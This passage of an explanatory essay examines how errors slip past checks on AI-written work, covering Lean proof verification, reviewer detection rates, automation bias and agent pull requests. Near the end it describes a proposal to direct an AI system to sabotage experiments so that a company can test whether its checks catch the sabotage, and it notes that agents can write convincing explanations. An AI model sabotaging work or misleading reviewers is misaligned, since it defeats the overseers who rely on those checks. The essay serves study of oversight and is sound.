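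| What could be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Run Lean's kernel |
| The proof relies on an unproved assumption | List all its axioms |
| The code tricks Lean or bypasses the kernel | Build it in isolation and check it with several independent kernels |
| The statement doesn't mean what its author intended | Have a person read the statement and its definitions |

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why it is important to list the axioms a proof uses. The security company found that Lean's logic and its compiled code returned different results when extracting a piece of text from an impossibly distant position. One returned nothing and the other the whole text. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the marks of a valid proof.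 But the list of axioms contained an extra entry, showing that the proof relied on the compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Anthropic's proof passed the stricter checks. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted it. An error would now require something like a bug that both kernels share, which is very unlikely.

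Even a perfect check shows only that a proof is correct, not that the theorem is new or interesting, which the reviewers of the AI-written papers had to judge. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result but a great deal about formalization, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

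### Does the statement say what was meant?

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement is the one its author had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would find this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required a to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no whole number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

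For Fermat's Last Theorem, the risk that the formal statement doesn't match the claim is very small. The statement fits on one line, Mathlib already contains a version that experts have checked, and Anthropic's team derived that version from its own statement. When Mathlib has no such version, the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* call for a Lean expert to confirm the match. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has formalized, similarly warns that people still need to verify the statements.

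The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes omits the main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every paper in full, and the missing parts may well be correct, but a reader who assumes full coverage would trust those parts more than the check justifies. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

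The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of unusual groups that Mathlib mostly lacks. In mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the theorem's list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and therefore impossible to prove. This reasoning works less well for a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much can still be complete.

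Someone therefore still has to read the definitions, but this is far less work than checking the whole proof. The 5,600 lines amount to about one for every 7,700 lines of Lean in Axiom's formalization.

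## How many errors human checkers miss

A proof checker can verify every step of a proof, but the last check on most code, briefs and papers is a person reading them. Some faulty work gets past that person, and nobody has a list of it. The amount depends on p, the share of items that are faulty before the check, and on the detection rate d, the share of faulty items that the check stops. If reviewers never reject a sound item, then

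$$\text{faulty share of accepted items} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The numerator is the share of all items that are faulty but accepted, and the denominator is the share of all items that reviewers accept.

Suppose developers at a company submit 1,000 changes a month, 10% of them faulty, and reviewers stop 60% of the faulty ones. Then 40 faulty changes get through, or 4.3% of the 940 accepted. With AI, the developers submit 2,000 changes, still 10% faulty, and the busier reviewers stop only half of the faulty ones. Then 100 get through, or 5.3% of the 1,900 accepted.

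The faulty share of accepted changes rises by only one percentage point, but users face two and a half times as many faults. A manager who counted only the faults that reviewers caught would see the number rise from 60 to 100 and think review had improved. To keep missed errors at 40 with twice the volume, reviewers would have to stop 80% of faulty changes. If they still stopped only half, the faulty share of submitted changes would have to fall from 10% to 4%.

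Reviewers also reject some sound work, which the formula ignores. If they rejected a tenth of the sound changes in the first month, the 40 missed errors would make up 4.7% of accepted changes, because fewer changes would be accepted.

Company records usually show only the errors that checkers caught. If checkers caught 60 faulty changes among 1,000, they could have missed 40 out of 100, a detection rate of 60%, or 240 out of 300, a rate of 20%. Researchers therefore have to estimate the detection rate separately.

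### Two ways to estimate the detection rate

Researchers can plant errors and count how many a checker finds. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted bugs, the detection rate is about 60%. If the reviewer also reports 24 real bugs, there were probably about 40 real ones, of which the reviewer missed 16. With only 50 planted bugs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%.

This method assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A flipped comparison sign may be much easier to notice than a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted, which would make the estimated share of errors caught too high. Reviewers may also read more carefully in an experiment than on a busy workday. The estimate can be too low if the planted errors are unusually subtle, or if reviewers lack the tools and project knowledge they would normally have.

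The alternative is to have two people check the same work independently. Biologists use the same idea to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Suppose one checker finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second checker found 12 of the first checker's 30 errors, or 40%. If that rate holds for all errors, 24 is 40% of the total:

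$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each person found, and m is the number both found. Together they found 42 different errors, so about 18 remain.

Comparing two checkers' lists works on real errors, but the estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to find. If the work contained another 40 errors too subtle for either person, the lists would be the same and the estimated total would still be 60, but the true number missed would be 58, not 18. The estimate is also too low if the checkers talk to each other during the check, because their lists become more alike. If one person looks for security flaws and the other for wrong results, they will share few finds and the estimate will be too high. When the overlap is small, chance also has a large effect on the estimate. With 9 shared errors instead of 12, the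 estimated total would be 80 instead of 60.

Two AI reviewers built on similar models probably miss similar errors, so comparing their lists would tend to overstate the share of errors they found.

### What peer reviewers find

The classic experiments with planted errors predate language models and give a rough baseline for human checkers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. The 221 who responded found an average of two. 10% found four or more, and 16% found none.

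In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect.

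Individual reviewers therefore found about 25% to 33% of the serious errors. These are rates per error, but the formula above needs a rate per item. A paper with eight errors gives a reviewer eight chances to notice that something is wrong. If each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding each error, 10% of reviewers would find none of the eight. In fact, 16% found none, which suggests that some reviewers hardly looked. If a paper had only one serious error, a single reviewer would miss it about three times out of four.

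Journals usually ask several people to review a paper. Three independent reviewers who each catch 25% of errors would together catch 58%, but real reviewers tend to notice the same errors, so adding reviewers helps less than this calculation implies. In the experiment by Schroter and colleagues, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, far above the average for all major errors.

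Both experiments are old and come from medicine, and the reviewers had only the text. Logs from an automated research system can help with the lack of information beyond the text, since the AI auditor did better when it had them. But the experiments are a good reason not to treat acceptance by reviewers as evidence that a paper has few errors. The arXiv estimate that almost four in five nonexistent references got past moderators is another reason, though moderators weren't specifically looking for them.

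### What code reviewers find

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between reviewers may be how readily they report a problem.

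The detection rate also depends on the instructions reviewers receive. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants code changes with vulnerabilities to review. Participants asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to detect the vulnerability, and adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. A reviewer who misses a flaw in an ordinary review may therefore be able to find it when asked to look for security problems, much like the agents that wrote insecure code but identified the flaw when asked to look for bugs.

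This suggests that telling reviewers which risks to look for would be an easy way to improve reviews of AI-written code. But the experiment doesn't show what reviewers would overlook while concentrating on security, and a reviewer with a fixed amount of time might miss more errors of other kinds.

### Over-trust in AI output

A checker may look less carefully at output because it came from a system that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. It may explain why people with an early coding assistant wrote less secure code while feeling more confident in it.

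In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. Many of them evidently accepted an answer they could have improved on without help. Because the problem was chosen to be hard for GPT-4, the result shows how much harm a wrong answer can do but not how often such harm occurs.

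In a 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received the original advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 28 points.

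All the doctors had taken a course on AI that included evaluating its output critically, so training evidently did not remove the problem. But the trial was small and was about medical diagnosis. Programmers can run code and lawyers can look up a case, which should make some errors easier to catch.

Over-trust could cancel the benefit of a better model. If the share of faulty changes at the invented company fell from 10% to 5%, but reviewers became less careful and caught 20% of faults instead of 60%, 40 faulty changes in every 1,000 would get through, the same as before. None of these trials tested whether code reviewers become that much less careful as models improve.

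Accountability may help reviewers catch more errors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Reviewers also need to be able to read and debug code, and AI use may erode those skills. Engineers who used AI in the Anthropic trial did worse at both.

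In the study by Newman and colleagues, reviewers at a large software company said they used to trust experienced colleagues enough to read their code less closely than a beginner's. Now they often can't tell how much of the code a colleague has read, and one said that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

### AI as an additional reviewer

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI reviewers by having contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. A version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code caught more bugs than people paid to review it, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

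That model is long out of date, and the human reviewers were contractors reading unfamiliar code, not maintainers of the project. The study's design is still useful because it measured misses and false alarms for people, AI and the two together.

How much an AI reviewer adds depends on how many errors it finds that the human reviewer misses. If a person catches 50% of errors, an AI catches 40%, and their misses are independent, both miss 30% of errors (0.5 × 0.6), so together they catch 70%. If the AI finds only errors that the person also finds, the total stays at 50%. The person may also read less carefully because the AI has already checked the code. With independent misses, the pair would catch fewer errors than the person used to catch alone if the person's own detection rate fell from 50% to below about 17%.

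In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers who used AI for review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. Of those who saw AI-generated comments, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. But 23% of AI users had it post its review comments automatically without editing. Developers can't report errors that both they and the AI overlooked, so these answers are weak evidence of what share of errors they catch.

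*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared the outcomes of agents' pull requests on GitHub by who reviewed them. Its main comparison covers pull requests that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes.

| Outcome | AI reviewers only | Human reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 281 | 1,176 |
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
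| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

The merge rates are weak support for Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that AI should not replace human reviewers, though that may be good advice. A person who comments on a pull request has already shown some interest in it, and unwanted pull requests may attract only automatic comments. A reviewer that catches more errors would also stop more faulty changes and so have a lower merge rate.

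The researchers also classified the AI reviewers' comments on the 98 closed pull requests. In 60% of these pull requests, less than a third of the comments concerned something important, such as a crash, a vulnerability or a design problem. The researchers think the unimportant comments contributed to the pull requests' failure. But they did not classify the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been unimportant just as often. The result is better evidence that the tools wasted human reviewers' attention than that the tools caused good changes to fail.

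### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 16% had some human participation. These figures show how often a review was recorded, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers missed.

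Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody read it and approved it silently, so the 61% may include changes that people read before merging. At the company with the order to double output, about half of all pull requests got only a silent approval, so this definition could affect the figure a great deal.

The difference in human participation also depends on which projects are compared. It almost disappeared when Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in their data.

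| Recorded review in the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People in these projects were about as likely to take part in reviewing an agent's changes as a person's. The comparison does not adjust for size or difficulty. If agents' changes were larger or had more faults, reviewers could still miss more errors at the same level of participation.

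About 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues treat these instructions separately from direct human review. The instructions may still reflect real checking, because someone has to notice a problem before asking an agent to fix it. The direct review category also includes comments such as "thanks", so it overstates how much careful evaluation took place.

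Other evidence suggests that people do spend effort on AI-written code once they start discussing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code had more faults, or that the agents needed more attempts to fix them.

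Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, who generally did not reject a pull request just because AI had written it. They were more willing to spend time on one that had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it. This seems a sensible way to use limited attention, provided reviewers sometimes verify these signs, since an agent can easily write a convincing explanation.

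### Less comment per line in AI research code

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares AI developers' public code from early 2024, before its researchers could detect any AI use, with their public code from late 2025 to June 2026. The data cover 224 organizations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

Among changes without detected AI use, the share that a human reviewed held steady outside the accounts with very high volume. The number of comments per thousand lines of reviewed code declined more clearly, falling by June 2026 to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46% for those without.

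Comments per line may have declined because reviewers spread a similar number of comments over far more code. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.83 times as much. If the number of comments had stayed the same, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of their earlier level. The measured decline is similar, although the groups behind the two figures are not identical.

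Whether this led to more missed errors depends on the added code. Long but simple tests may need fewer comments per line than a change to the way a model learns. Better automatic checks could also leave reviewers with fewer small mistakes to point out. The fall among pull requests without detected AI use is also hard to interpret, because the researchers could detect AI only when it left traces.

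The same paper cites a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which lower participation in code review predicted more defects after release. That study concerned human-written software, and the relationship may have changed now that automated reviewers and agents' own tests catch some of the same faults. The decline in comments is still a reasonable warning sign, but the number of missed errors can't be calculated from it.

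Developers' accounts also suggest less careful checking. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. 47% said this happened more often with AI-assisted programming than before, and 19% said it happened less often. Pressure to review faster had become more common for 42% and less common for 13%.

In the survey, 40% of respondents said they saw subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said they saw it less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Checkers can miss such code because it may pass every test and look right to anyone who doesn't know the wider system. The survey gives no rate of missed errors, since respondents could count only the faults that someone had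 noticed.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Research reviewers also have to judge whether a project is promising, and there is often no agreed answer to check their judgment against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better.

For each research question, four researchers separately scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the preferences of one pair with those of the other, so people could not raise the measured agreement by persuading their discussion partner. Agreement was only 53% before the discussions. After them, it was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the earlier disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a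 proposal.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher's scores would match the experts' labels on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60%. In the full paper, they report model scores from about 41% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

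With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Picking the best of many models also inflates the result, because the highest of 20 scores from guessing would average about 60%. The main result is weak evidence that Fable 5 has any ability. It may have some, since it scored 69% on a different set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

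For the human figure, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores in a comparison could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. They also chose pairs with large differences in human scores, which made the test easier for people, though not necessarily for models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

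Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

AI did better in another test of research judgment. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management, but models trained further on journals' publication decisions outperformed both the leading models and human experts. Training can therefore improve a language model's judgment, although learning which pitches journals favor is different from learning which ones are sound.

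Neither test measures how many errors people miss. A proposal can be free of mistakes and still not be worth a year of work, and experts can agree on a proposal even if it has a flaw none of them noticed. The 77% in *TASTE* is a rate of agreement between people, so it doesn't mean that they miss 23% of errors.

### Measuring missed errors in ordinary work

An organization could estimate its own detection rate instead of relying on experiments done elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes two proposals by Chan and colleagues for companies that automate AI research. One is to plant errors by directing an AI system to sabotage experiments, then see whether the company's usual checks catch the sabotage. The other is to trace the origins of discovered defects and record how much human and automated review each had received. Tracing uses real errors,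 but it can take months and misses errors that nobody discovers.

The paper proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research without letting them use AI to answer. This would measure how well they understand the work, not how many errors it contains. It might reveal that nobody could check an important part, but no company has yet tried it.

The most direct option is to recheck a random sample of accepted work. If 5% of accepted changes are faulty, a thorough check of 45 randomly chosen changes has a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty change. Measuring that rate to within about two percentage points would take a sample of roughly 450. The recheck also has to be much better than the first check. If it found only half of the remaining faulty changes, the estimated rate would be half the true rate, so the organization would still need planted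 errors or a second independent checker to find out how reliable the recheck was.
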